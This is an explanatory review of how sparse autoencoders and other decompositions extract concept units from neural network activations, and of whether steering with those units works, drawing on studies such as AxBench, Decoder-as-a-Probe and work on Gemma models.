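# Steering models with disentangled concept units, and whether those units carry over to new data

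## Concept units and the data they are drawn from

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers from the previous layer's list. At each layer, a language model computes one list for every token (a word or part of a word), and an image model computes one for every patch of the picture. Each list is called an activation and can be written as a vector x in d-dimensional space. Interpretability research tries to work out what these numbers represent. Much of it rewrites each activation as a sum of contributions from concept units, each meant to represent one thing a person could name, such as a dog's snout, a date, or a polite tone. If this succeeds, a researcher can see which concepts are present in the model's processing of an input. Researchers can also try to change the output by turning a unit up or down while the model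 runs, which is called steering.

How far to trust such units depends on whether changing a unit changes the model's behaviour in the way its name suggests, and whether the units still describe and steer the model on data unlike the data researchers used to find and name them.

### Why single neurons are not enough

The obvious candidate for a concept unit is the neuron, meaning one entry of the activation at a layer where the network applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately. Some neurons do seem to respond to a single concept. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that fire for curves of one orientation and only weakly for straight lines or sharp corners. But another neuron in the same network responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images generated to activate that neuron as strongly as possible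 contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so the neuron is not detecting some subtle shape that cats and cars share.

A neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts is polysemantic, and one that responds to a single concept is monosemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Polysemantic neurons are awkward to reason about because their meanings multiply. Olah and colleagues count a connection between two neurons with five meanings each as 25 connections. Steering with these neurons is also awkward, because turning down the Korean text also affects the citations.

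The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues worked out on very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, not necessarily one of the axes. A d-dimensional space has room for only d directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions nearly at right angles grows exponentially with d. A network can therefore store many more concepts than it has neurons, but with some interference, because one active concept looks like slight activity in others. The interference is low when concepts are sparse, meaning few are present in any one input.

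Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon. Such an arrangement leads directly to polysemantic neurons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the feature directions learned in training need not line up with the axes, which the architecture fixes.

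Sparsity also matters for recovering the concepts. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with colours. Three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart, stand for red, green and blue. A dark red (one third of full red, nothing else) lands on the same point as a salmon made of full red, two thirds green and two thirds blue, so the two can't be told apart from the point alone. If every colour may use at most two of the three ingredients, each point represents only one colour, but this limit excludes salmon and white, which need all three.

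Superposition is still a hypothesis about large models, and polysemantic neurons can also arise without it. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each followed by a different next token. The prediction loss is ¾ ln 3 (about 0.82) if the neuron fires for only one feature, and ln 2 (about 0.69) if it fires for two. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even without superposition. This is partly why they gave up on training language models whose neurons each respond to one feature, and instead decomposed the activations of a trained model.

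### Rewriting an activation as a sum

A decomposition is a rule that replaces an activation with a weighted sum of directions:

x ≈ Dz + b

Each column of the matrix D is the direction for one concept unit, and together the columns form the dictionary. Each entry of the vector z gives the strength of one unit on this input, and b is an offset that stays the same for all inputs. The reconstruction error is x − Dz − b. A decomposition is lossless if this error is zero for every input.

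Suppose x = (3, 4) and b = 0. The dictionary (1, 0), (0, 1) is just the two neurons, and rebuilding x with it takes two units, with values 3 and 4. If the dictionary also includes the direction (0.6, 0.8), one unit with value 5 is enough. If a concept lies along that third direction, the one-unit description is better.

The drawback of the larger dictionary is that it allows infinitely many descriptions of x, since the values (3 − 0.6t, 4 − 0.8t, t) rebuild x exactly for every t. We therefore need a rule for choosing one, and one option is to keep the total of the values small. As t goes from 0 to 5, the total falls from 7 to 5, and at t = 5 only the third unit is still active.

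A sparse autoencoder (SAE) builds this choice into its training. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and Bricken and colleagues applied the method to language models at about the same time. An SAE is a small separate network that takes in the activations of the model under study, which itself stays as it was. Its encoder computes the unit values,

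z = ReLU(Ex + c),

where ReLU sets every negative number to zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation,

x̂ = Dz + b.

Training adjusts E, c, D and b to make the following loss small on average over a large number of activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a constant λ times the sum of the unit values, which are never negative. In the standard design, set out in *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), the columns of D also keep a fixed length. Otherwise, training could make the values smaller and the columns longer, which would shrink the second term without changing the reconstruction.

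As a side effect, the penalty shrinks the reconstruction. In the same example with λ = 1, the best value for the third unit is 4.5 rather than 5. The squared error is then 0.25 and the penalty 4.5, for a total of 4.75, while perfect reconstruction would give a total of 5. The SAE therefore returns (2.7, 3.6) instead of (3, 4), even though its dictionary contains exactly the right direction. A larger λ gives fewer active units and a larger error. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest values.

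Real dictionaries are much bigger. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 units, trained on eight billion activations.

No one has a list of the concepts that a language model really uses, so the loss measures sparsity and reconstruction accuracy instead. An SAE can do well on both without finding those concepts. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active unit per input could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly and yield no insight. Squires and Ravikumar (2026) note in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* that the same SAE trained from different random seeds can also arrive at very different units.

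*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) shows that several older methods solve the same reconstruction problem under other constraints. The main alternatives differ from an SAE as follows.

- Principal component analysis (PCA) takes directions at right angles, in order of how much of the data's variance they capture, and generally gives every unit a nonzero value on every input.
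- Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows no negative numbers in the dictionary or in the values, so contributions can add up but never cancel.
- Transcoders have the same encoder and decoder but a different target: from what goes into a layer they predict what comes out.
- Clustering methods sort activations into groups. The simplest, k-means, describes each activation by the centre of one group and nothing else. Others group the inputs that drive a single neuron, and one of these, from Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, then splits the neuron into subunits that add up exactly to the original.

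### Three jobs for the probing dataset

The probing dataset is the data researchers use to fit a decomposition or name its units. The term covers up to three purposes, and a paper may use different data for each.

Fitting determines the dictionary of concept units, and the data used for fitting limit which concepts it can contain. Bağcı and colleagues say that the choice of probing dataset defines which concepts their method can extract. For example, a picture collection without violins is unlikely to produce a violin unit.

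A fitted unit is only a column of numbers, so the next step is to name it. The common procedure is to collect the inputs on which the unit's value is highest and look for what they have in common. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) call this MaxAct in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*. Often another language model writes the description. Karvonen and colleagues then test the description by asking the same model to predict which texts in a new set activate the unit. The set includes texts that activate it weakly and texts chosen at random.

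The last step is choosing which unit to edit and how strongly. To find the units for a concept, Karvonen and colleagues compare each unit's average value on examples with and without the concept. To remove a model's knowledge of biology, they look for units that fire more often on biology texts than on WikiText, a general collection, and then force those units to a negative value whenever they fire. Someone also has to choose that value by testing it on data.

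SAEs and transcoders need data for all three jobs, typically a huge general collection for fitting and a small labelled one for choosing. PCA, NMF and k-means also need data for all three, but in the image work that Fel and colleagues review, the fitting set is often just the pictures of one class, so the units for "rabbit" come from rabbit pictures. Single neurons require no fitting. DUNE splits a neuron into groups using the neuron's strongest examples, so fitting and naming both depend on the same narrow set of data. A steering vector is a direction added to activations, often the average difference between examples with a behaviour and examples without it. Its name comes in advance from the labels, and the examples also determine its direction, so only its strength remains to be chosen.

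### What similar examples leave open

Suppose the ten images that most strongly activate a unit all show pets. They are evidence of what activates the unit at the top of its range on one dataset. That isn't enough to justify calling it the pet unit and steering with it, because the unit may respond to other things at lower activations or on other data, and the images don't show how it affects the model's output.

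Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) use a small example in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* to show why a neuron's name should not be judged only on the inputs that activate it most strongly. Their dataset is six pictures, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron activates on the first three. "Pet" and "animal" both fit those three, so both get a perfect score if only strongly activating pictures count. But "animal" also fits the other three, where the neuron is inactive. Dividing the overlap between "neuron active" and "concept present" by their union takes those pictures into account and gives "pet" 1 and "animal" 0.5. Oikarinen and colleagues ran two tests on 18 scoring methods, making a concept's labels too narrow in one and too broad in the other, and checked whether the score dropped. Only five methods passed, and scoring on the strongest inputs alone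 was not one of them.

Naming a unit from a single dataset can cause a worse error than a slightly too broad name. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early language model. Among questions from the website Quora, the ones that activated the neuron most strongly were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences were statements about events that began with a date. In novels, they were about people taking something out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Someone who saw only one of these sets could have confidently given the neuron a different name in each case. Across four datasets, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

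Random directions seemed as interpretable as neurons. Both annotators saw a pattern in 82% of the top-ten lists for random directions and 80% of those for neurons, compared with 14% for sentences drawn at random. This is partly because BERT places similar sentences close together, so the far end of almost any direction holds a group of similar sentences, and the dataset determines which group. The study covers only 25 neurons in one model, and SAE units are meant to be cleaner than neurons, so its numbers do not apply to SAE units. But SAE units are inspected in the same way, and in this study that method produced convincing names for directions that nobody had any reason to think were meaningful.

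A unit's name describes only what activates the unit, even if the name holds on every dataset. Steering also requires knowing how a change in the unit's value affects later parts of the network. One way to describe this effect is to compare the unit's direction with the vectors that the model uses to score possible next words, and list the words whose scores the unit raises. In an example from Shu and colleagues, the two descriptions agree. The text that activates the unit most strongly is about cooking starch, and the unit raises the scores of "food" and "products". They also cite work in which descriptions based on outputs showed more promise for controlling a model's text than descriptions based on inputs, which suggests that the two do not always match.

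Bricken and colleagues argue that in a good decomposition, the description of when a unit is active has to make sense on diverse data, including examples invented to test it, and changing the unit has to affect later layers in a way that fits that description. They add that the SAE loss does not measure the units' effects on the model's output, so those effects are a fair check on the units. It also means that an SAE can reconstruct activations well using some directions that the rest of the network barely uses.

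## Detecting a concept and steering by it

When researchers steer with a unit, they expect the output to match the concept the unit is named after, and sometimes it does. In 2024, Anthropic steered a language model toward responses about the Golden Gate Bridge by turning up a single SAE unit (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025, *SAEs Are Good for Steering*). But one success is weak evidence about other units, and in later experiments many units had names that accurately described the inputs that activated them but were poor predictors of how steering would change the output.

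### Ways of editing a unit

Take a unit with direction d (its column in the dictionary) and value z on the current input. The simplest edit adds a multiple of the direction to the activation:

x′ = x + αd

*Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also multiplies α by a scale for the unit, such as its maximum value, so that the same α gives a comparable push for different units.

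Other edits choose a new value z′ for the unit. Clamping sets z′ to a constant, whatever the input. Zeroing sets z′ = 0, which removes the unit's contribution. There are then two ways to get back to an activation. One keeps the reconstruction error:

x′ = x + (z′ − z)d

The other drops the error, by decoding the edited unit values and using the result in place of the activation. With x̂ for the SAE's reconstruction, this gives

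x′ = x̂ + (z′ − z)d

The SAE in the earlier example returned (2.7, 3.6) for the activation (3, 4), an error of (0.3, 0.4). Its active unit has direction (0.6, 0.8) and value 4.5. Clamping that unit to 10 gives (6.3, 8.4) if the error is kept and (6, 8) if it is dropped. Zeroing the unit gives (0.3, 0.4) with the error and (0, 0) without it. If the unit is unchanged, keeping the error returns the original activation, but dropping it still replaces (3, 4) with (2.7, 3.6). Dropping the error therefore means that some of the change in the model's output comes from the SAE's inaccuracy rather than from changing the unit.

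Arad and colleagues drop the error when they steer. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, keep the error when they test how much a task depends on a group of units. To measure the effect of a single unit, they drop the error from both of the runs they compare, one with x̂ and one with x̂ − zd, so the runs differ only in that unit.

The edits also differ in how much they affect different inputs. Adding αd moves every activation by the same amount. Clamping to a high value changes activations most where the unit was inactive, and very little where it was already near the chosen value. Zeroing changes nothing unless the unit is active, so it can show what a unit contributes to texts that activate it, but not whether the unit could introduce its concept into an unrelated text.

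### What steering assumes

Suppose a unit fires on text about weddings. To conclude that a higher value will make the model write about weddings, one has to assume four things:

1. The unit fires on weddings, and not on something that merely accompanies them in the probing dataset.
2. The unit's direction d is the direction in which the model itself writes the concept, meaning that activations move along d when a wedding comes up.
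3. Later layers read that direction, meaning that their output depends on how far the activation extends along it, and they respond by producing text about weddings.
4. The edited activation stays in the range where later layers behave normally.

The texts that activate the unit most strongly are evidence about only the first assumption. Any of the others can be false even if the unit's name is correct.

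The dictionary may not even have a unit for the concept a user wants. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 65,536 units on the activations of CLIP, an image encoder, and matched each unit to the closest entry in a list of concepts. The units covered 96.3% of Broden, a list of 1,197 mostly simple visual concepts, but only 72.8% and 55.3% of two longer lists related to ImageNet, the picture collection on which the SAE was trained. They covered 28% of a list of 20,000 common English words, although many of those words name nothing a picture could show.

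### Reading directions and writing directions

The best direction for detecting a concept is often different from the direction in which the model writes it. Consider activations with two entries,

x = s(1, 0) + n(1, 1),

where s is the strength of the concept and n is noise, or anything else that varies independently of the concept. The first entry is s + n and the second is n. Subtracting the second from the first gives exactly s, so the noise-free detector has weights (1, −1). But a model that wants more of the concept and the same n has to move along (1, 0). The second entry carries no information about the concept. The detector gives it as much weight as the first because it is useful for cancelling the noise.

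Steering along the detector's weights would still raise the concept. Since (1, −1) = 2(1, 0) − (1, 1), adding (1, −1) to x raises s by 2 and lowers n by 1. If n is the formality of the text, the edit also makes the text less formal.

Even a perfect detector doesn't determine the direction along which the model writes the concept. If the model wrote it along (2, 1) or (3, 2), with the same noise, the weights (1, −1) would still return exactly s.

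The example comes from Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Their two entries are measurements of brain activity, and the noise is something like a heartbeat. They warn that a surgeon who used a classifier's weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue. In another of their examples, two classes differ on average only in the first measurement, but the noise in the two measurements is correlated. The best linear classifier gives the second measurement twice the weight of the first, which raises the correlation between its output and the class to 0.92, from 0.83 for the first measurement alone.

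Haufe and colleagues call the detector's weights a filter and the writing direction a pattern. They also show how to get from one to the other. For a single detector with weights w, whose output is wᵀx, the pattern is

a = Cov(x, wᵀx) / Var(wᵀx).

This measures how much each entry of x tends to change when the detector's output rises by one. In the two-entry example, the output is s, which is independent of n, so the formula gives (1, 0).

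The same issue arises inside neural networks. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) points out that the noise largely determines the direction of a linear model's weights. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) tests this for concept activation vectors, concept directions that researchers often take from a classifier's weights. In one simulation, the concept lies along the first axis and the noise is rotated to different angles. The pattern matches the concept's true direction precisely, while the classifier's weights deviate from it. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) therefore gives each concept in a vision network two directions, one for reading the concept and one for writing it.

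An SAE's encoder works as a filter, and the reconstruction loss makes its decoder close to a pattern. With a single unit and fixed values z, the direction d that minimises the average of ‖x − zd‖² is the average of zx divided by the average of z². Apart from the subtraction of means, this is the formula for the pattern. So it makes sense to steer with the decoder's direction, since steering with the encoder's weights is more likely to alter whatever those weights serve to cancel.

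The decoder's direction can still be wrong, because it includes whatever tends to vary with the concept in the probing dataset. Suppose n now tends to rise by 0.5 whenever s rises by 1. The detector (1, −1) still reads s perfectly, but the best decoder direction is now (1.5, 0.5), which is (1, 0) plus half of (1, 1). Steering with it adds half a unit of n for each unit of s. A steering vector made from the difference between two averages has the same problem.

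### Whether later layers use the direction

An outside classifier may easily read a concept from a direction that the model's later layers don't use. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (de Senneville, Bou et al., 2026) compares reading and steering in Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that answers questions about images. Its image encoder turns a picture into vectors, which a language model takes as input along with the question. Emb-Lens, an existing method, reads these vectors by comparing them with the model's input vectors for words. Choosing among four colours, it picked the right one for 51.7% of objects, about twice the rate of guessing. De Senneville and colleagues then shifted an object's vectors from one colour's direction toward another's and asked the model about the colour. With Emb-Lens directions, the model named the target colour in only 6.8% of cases.

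The study's trained probes, which are classifiers fitted to labelled activations, had a similar gap for object names. The table gives the percentages of correct readings and successful edits. Each category had four possible answers, and the edits were of the same relative size. Each method had 16 examples per concept, except Emb-Lens, which needs none.

| Method | Colour: reading | Colour: steering | Object name: reading | Object name: steering |
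|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emb-Lens | 51.7 | 6.8 | 61.4 | 4.7 |
| Class averages | 49.4 | 19.8 | 84.0 | 21.3 |
| Trained probe | 55.0 | 26.0 | 86.8 | 9.7 |
| Decoder-as-a-Probe | 72.5 | 83.5 | 78.7 | 43.8 |

The trained probe was the best at detecting object names but one of the worst at steering them. More data didn't help it steer object names. With 256 examples per concept, its success rate was 5.0%, although its success rate for colours rose to 57.0%.

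Decoder-as-a-Probe, the method that steered best, takes its directions from the language model's own response to the image. The researcher asks a question such as which word best describes the object's colour, then calculates how small changes in the object's vectors would change the vector from which the model scores its next word. Averaging over several images gives a matrix J. If w is the vector with which the model scores a particular word, Jᵀw is the direction in which that word's score rises fastest. To change yellow to red, the method moves the object's vectors along

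δ = Jᵀ(w_red − w_yellow).

Unlike in the two-entry example, this method can use the same direction for reading and steering because its detector approximates the one the model uses. If later layers in that example computed the first entry minus the second, a step of length 1 along (1, −1) would raise their result by about 1.41, while a step of the same length along (1, 0) would raise it by only 1. The step along (1, −1) would therefore be more efficient, even though it also changes n. Steering along an outside detector's direction may not have this advantage, because the rest of the model may combine the entries differently.

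The comparison somewhat favours Decoder-as-a-Probe, because its directions come from how the model answers questions, and success means changing an answer. De Senneville and colleagues reduced this advantage by wording the test question differently. A less efficient direction might also succeed with a larger edit. Neither the advantage nor the edit size seems likely to explain the whole gap between 6.8% and 83.5%. However, the result concerns a model's answers about images and involves no SAE units.

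Arad and colleagues tested SAE units in the language models Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each unit, they listed the 20 tokens whose scores its direction raises most. The unit's input score is the fraction of its top activating tokens that appear in this list. A high input score means that the unit activates on the same tokens that its direction promotes.

The output score measures what happens when someone turns the unit up. Arad and colleagues start with a neutral prompt, "In my experience," and add ten times the largest unit value on that prompt. They then look at the listed token that ranks highest in the model's prediction. If it has rank r and probability p, and the vocabulary has V tokens, they compute

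P = (1 − r/V)p.

The output score is P after the edit minus P before it. It is close to 1 if the edit makes one of the listed tokens almost certain to come next, and close to 0 if the edit leaves them all improbable.

Two units show how far input and output scores can diverge. One, in layer 8, fires on "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Steering with it at moderate strength has no useful effect on a sentence beginning "She saw a", and at high strength it makes the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The other unit, in layer 22, has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. The words on its list are all forms of "hair", and steering with it at a suitable strength makes the model write a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair is a mess. Someone choosing units by the words that activate them would probably pick the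 first and miss the second.

In a random sample of 100 units from each layer, units in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third the reverse was true, and in between both scores were low. Few units scored high on both, and those that did often made the model produce words that go with the intended word instead of the word itself. For example, a unit for "contact" made the model repeat "lenses".

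Choosing units with high output scores improved steering. Arad and colleagues generated continuations of up to 20 tokens for 50 prompts and counted how many tokens came from the unit's list. The average was about 0.5 to 0.6 for unselected units and 1.1 to 1.4 for units with output scores of at least 0.9. This test is partly circular, because the output score and the count both go up when a unit promotes the tokens on its list. Their test on AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model scores the steered text from 0 to 2, is a better check. Keeping only units with output scores of at least 0.1 raised the average from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31.

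Those gains are factors of about 1.9 and 1.2. The paper's headline figure of two to three times uses as its baseline the scores the benchmark's creators published, which were lower than those Arad and colleagues got for the same unselected units. Selection also changes which concepts the average covers. It helps someone who wants to know which units work, but if the only unit for weddings has a low output score, selection removes it and leaves the user with no unit for that concept.

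### Units whose effects depend on the context

A unit may affect the output strongly, but in different ways for different prompts. Hoang and colleagues distinguish value-like units from pointer-like ones. A value-like unit stands for the same information wherever it appears, as a unit for Paris might in a question about capitals or a comparison of tourist destinations. A pointer-like unit supports an operation on whatever the prompt contains, such as copying an earlier word. Such a unit is unlikely to favour any particular word, since copying "apple" and copying "car" require different outputs.

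To find pointer-like units, the researchers gave Gemma-2-2B four tasks: copying a word that followed an earlier pattern, applying labels defined in the prompt, completing rules about invented words, and translating words after a few examples. Translation is a mixed case because it also draws on vocabulary the model learned in training. In three sparse autoencoders (SAEs) of about 65,000 units each, they selected units that were active on at least 90% of the examples and stayed active across different versions of the prompt. They found between 4 and 78 such units for each combination of task and SAE.

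Zeroing nine of these units in one SAE cut accuracy on the labelling task from 100% to 18.4%, whereas zeroing random groups of nine other units with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. In all 12 combinations of task and SAE, accuracy fell more with these units zeroed than with the random groups zeroed. Because the units in each group were zeroed together, the test doesn't show that every unit was necessary.

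Hoang and colleagues then zeroed each unit separately in up to 64 contexts and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. At the layer of the edit, the change is always −zd, so only its size varies, but later layers combine it with the rest of the context before it reaches the output. To check whether the effect had a stable direction, they scaled each set of score changes to length 1 and averaged their similarity over all pairs of contexts. An average near 1 means that removing the unit shifts the scores in nearly the same direction in every context.

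Only 3 of 239 pointer-like units passed this test, counting a unit once for each task it was selected for. Another 3 had effects that varied within a small number of directions. Of the rest, 74 were diffuse and 159 fitted none of the patterns the researchers looked for.

In the test for value-like units, the model had to name the country of a city. Together, the selected units could change the answer, for example by making the model place Paris in Japan, while preserving other facts about the city. Stable directions were just as rare here. Of the 10,632 units with enough data, 25 had one. But more of them had effects confined to a few directions or some other simple structure (14%, 36% and 30% in the three SAEs). Removing a unit for France might favour other countries in one sentence and other languages in another.

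This requirement is stricter than steering needs. The test uses the scores of every token, so a unit could reliably raise the score of "France" and still fail because its effects on other words vary. It also removes units instead of amplifying them, and it covers one layer of one fairly small model. Still, steering with αd relies on a fixed push having a predictable result, which seems unlikely for the copying and rule-following units. If a push helps the model copy "apple", that is no reason to expect it to help copy "car".

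### How strong an edit can be

Even a well-chosen direction fails if the steering strength is too high. The "hair" unit had produced a coherent sentence at a lower strength, but at a higher one it made the model write "hair" over and over. Later layers learned to process the activations the model normally produces, and adding a large enough multiple of d takes the activation outside that range.

Normalisation probably contributes to this. Language models usually rescale an activation to a standard length before using it. Suppose (0, 5) contains what the model needs to continue a sentence, and an edit adds 12 along (1, 0). The result, (12, 5), has length 13, and rescaling it to length 5 reduces the original content from 5 to about 1.9. If the edit adds 60 instead, only about 0.4 is left. A large edit can therefore remove most of the original content, even though the two are at right angles.

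A small push may do nothing, so researchers try several strengths. Wang and colleagues test six on five instructions, choose the best, and report its score on five others. Their score, taken from AxBench, combines ratings from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept (C), how well the text follows the instruction (I) and fluency (F):

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so text that only repeats "hair" gets no credit for mentioning hair. In their own generation test, Arad and colleagues instead discard steering strengths at which the model uses the listed words too often. From the rest, they choose one that balances frequent use of those words against how predictable the text is to another model. Both procedures look for damage in the text and don't directly check whether the activation has left its normal range, so an edit that distorts the model's processing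 without making the text worse would pass.

Dropping the reconstruction error can also take an activation out of range, even when the push is small. An edit can therefore fail because of the push's strength or the reconstruction, even if the unit is fine.

### Whether interpretable units steer better

If the four assumptions were usually true together, units that are easy to describe would also be good for steering. Wang and colleagues tested a version of this with 90 SAEs of about 16,000 units each, covering three language models, five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability with the SAEBench test of how well a unit's description predicts its activity on new texts. They measured steering with the score above, averaged over 100 units per SAE.

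They then checked, for every pair of SAEs, whether the more interpretable one also steered better. Kendall's rank coefficient, which is 1 if this is true of every pair and −1 if it is true of none, was 0.298. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.16 to 0.42, so the association is real but weak. It was clearest in the sparsest SAEs, with about 50 active units per token, where the coefficient was 0.54. In SAEs with more active units, the coefficient was not distinguishable from zero.

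Wang and colleagues suspected that units with little effect on the output were obscuring the relationship, so they looked for units that do have an effect. Their measure, the change in token confidence, ignores what a unit stands for. In the version they prefer, it compares the probability of the most likely next token before and after someone turns the unit up:

ΔC = −log p_after + log p_before

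They select units with large changes in either direction. In Gemma-2-2B, this raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328, compared with 0.233 when they selected units by output score. The other two models also improved, to 0.399 and 0.289. All three scores are still low on a scale that goes up to 2.

Among the selected units, the link between interpretability and steering almost disappeared. The coefficient fell to 0.082, with a confidence interval that included zero. Part of this drop may come from the selection method, which formed several subsets of units by the size of ΔC, measured how well each subset steered, and kept the best one for each SAE. Picking the best of several noisy results inflates the steering score and can weaken its correlation with other measures. The coefficient also compares whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether the more interpretable units within one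 SAE steer better than its other units.

Kulkarni and colleagues provide that comparison for the CLIP SAE. Their interpretability score measures how well a unit's activity across images matches its assigned concept. To measure steerability, they take a plain white image, clamp the unit to a fixed value throughout it, and pass the reconstructed activations to LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. They ask what the image shows and compare the one-word answer with the unit's concept. Dividing the units at the average of each score gives four groups:

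| | Low steerability | High steerability |
|---|---|---|
| Low interpretability | 36.26% | 25.03% |
| High interpretability | 19.87% | 18.84% |

Only 18.84% of the units are above average on both interpretability and steerability, but this share depends on the cutoff, and the average is a fairly arbitrary one. Comparing units with high interpretability to the rest is more informative. About 49% of the highly interpretable units also have high steerability, compared with 41% of the others. A unit with a good description is therefore slightly more likely to steer successfully, which fits the weak association that Wang and colleagues found in language models.

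Kulkarni and colleagues train for both interpretability and steerability. They remove the units with the lowest combined scores and add new ones for concepts that the user chooses. They train the new units to match those concepts, to restore the reconstruction accuracy lost in the removal, and to have an effect when used for steering. On average, this raised interpretability by 32.1% and steerability by 14.5% across two question-answering models and an image generator. Some of the improvement probably comes from the removal itself, since deleting the lowest-scoring units raises the average score.

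## Sparse autoencoder units compared with simpler steering methods

Even if some SAE units steer well, a user who only wants to control a model has simpler options, such as asking for the concept in the prompt. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with prompting, fine-tuning and several kinds of steering vector on the same concepts. Prompting steered best, and SAEs did poorly. Later papers dispute how much of the SAEs' poor performance is due to the units themselves.

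### How AxBench works

The benchmark's concepts are SAE labels. Wu and colleagues took them from Neuronpedia, a website that lists SAE units with short descriptions, most of them written by GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o mini. Examples are "Biographical information about a person" and "Layout attributes in a UI design context". They drew 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B (layers 10 and 20) and two in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B (layers 20 and 31).

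The trained methods get 144 examples per concept, each with an instruction and a response. The instructions come from existing collections of questions, coding tasks and maths problems. In half of the examples, GPT-4o mini wrote a response that includes the concept. In the other half, the Gemma model being tested answered the instruction as usual. An SAE unit needs none of these examples because its direction and label already exist.

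The detection task uses about 72 new passages per concept. Some are deliberately difficult and contain a related word in a different sense. For a concept about roots in mathematics, such a passage might mention the roots of a tree. Each method scores every passage, and its performance is measured by AUROC, the probability that a random passage with the concept scores higher than a random passage without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

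In the steering task, the model answers ten everyday instructions per concept while a method pushes it toward the concept. Wu and colleagues test each steering method at 14 strengths, choose the best strength for each concept on five of the instructions, and report the score on the other five. A language model gives each response the three ratings described earlier, for the concept (C), the instruction (I) and fluency (F), and the overall score is their harmonic mean.

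One instruction asks for an explanation of natural selection, and the concept is "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences". With prompting, Gemma-2-9B compares natural selection to an artist chiselling a sculpture. The ratings are C = 1, I = 2 and F = 2, so the score is

3 / (1/1 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 1.5.

With an SAE unit turned up, the model describes natural selection as a successful event with enthusiastic attendees. This answer is still fluent but less relevant, so the I rating falls to 1 and the score to 1.2. One of the trained steering vectors produces gibberish with a few cheerful phrases. That output is rated C = 1, I = 0 and F = 0, so its score is 0.

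Strong steering can score 0 because of a single 0 rating, since the ratings are combined with a harmonic mean. For example, a response that is full of the concept and clearly on topic but unreadable (C = 2, I = 2, F = 0) scores 0, while a readable response rated 1 on everything scores 1. An ordinary average would rank the unreadable response higher, at 1.33.

Because no response can score between 0 and 1, the SAEs' average of 0.165 means that at least 83% of their responses scored 0.

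### How the methods scored

Besides prompting, the table includes three kinds of fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning changes all of the model's weights, LoRA trains small additions to them, and LoReFT trains a small edit to the activations. For prompting, GPT-4o mini writes an instruction telling the model to include the concept, even where it seems out of place. The detection column gives the average AUROC over the four layers, and the other columns give steering scores.

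| Method | Detection | Steering average | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.698 | 0.731 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.701 | 0.722 |
| Full fine-tuning | – | 0.676 | – | – | 0.637 | 0.714 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.637 | 0.641 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.633 | 0.509 |
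| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.297 | 0.178 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.177 | 0.151 |
| SAE unit chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 | 0.186 | 0.143 | 0.166 | 0.132 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.095 | 0.091 |

Difference in means, the simplest kind of steering vector, beat the SAE in 58.7% of comparisons on the same concept, counting each tie as half a win. That lead is modest, and both methods are far behind prompting. The probe is another method that detects concepts well but steers badly.

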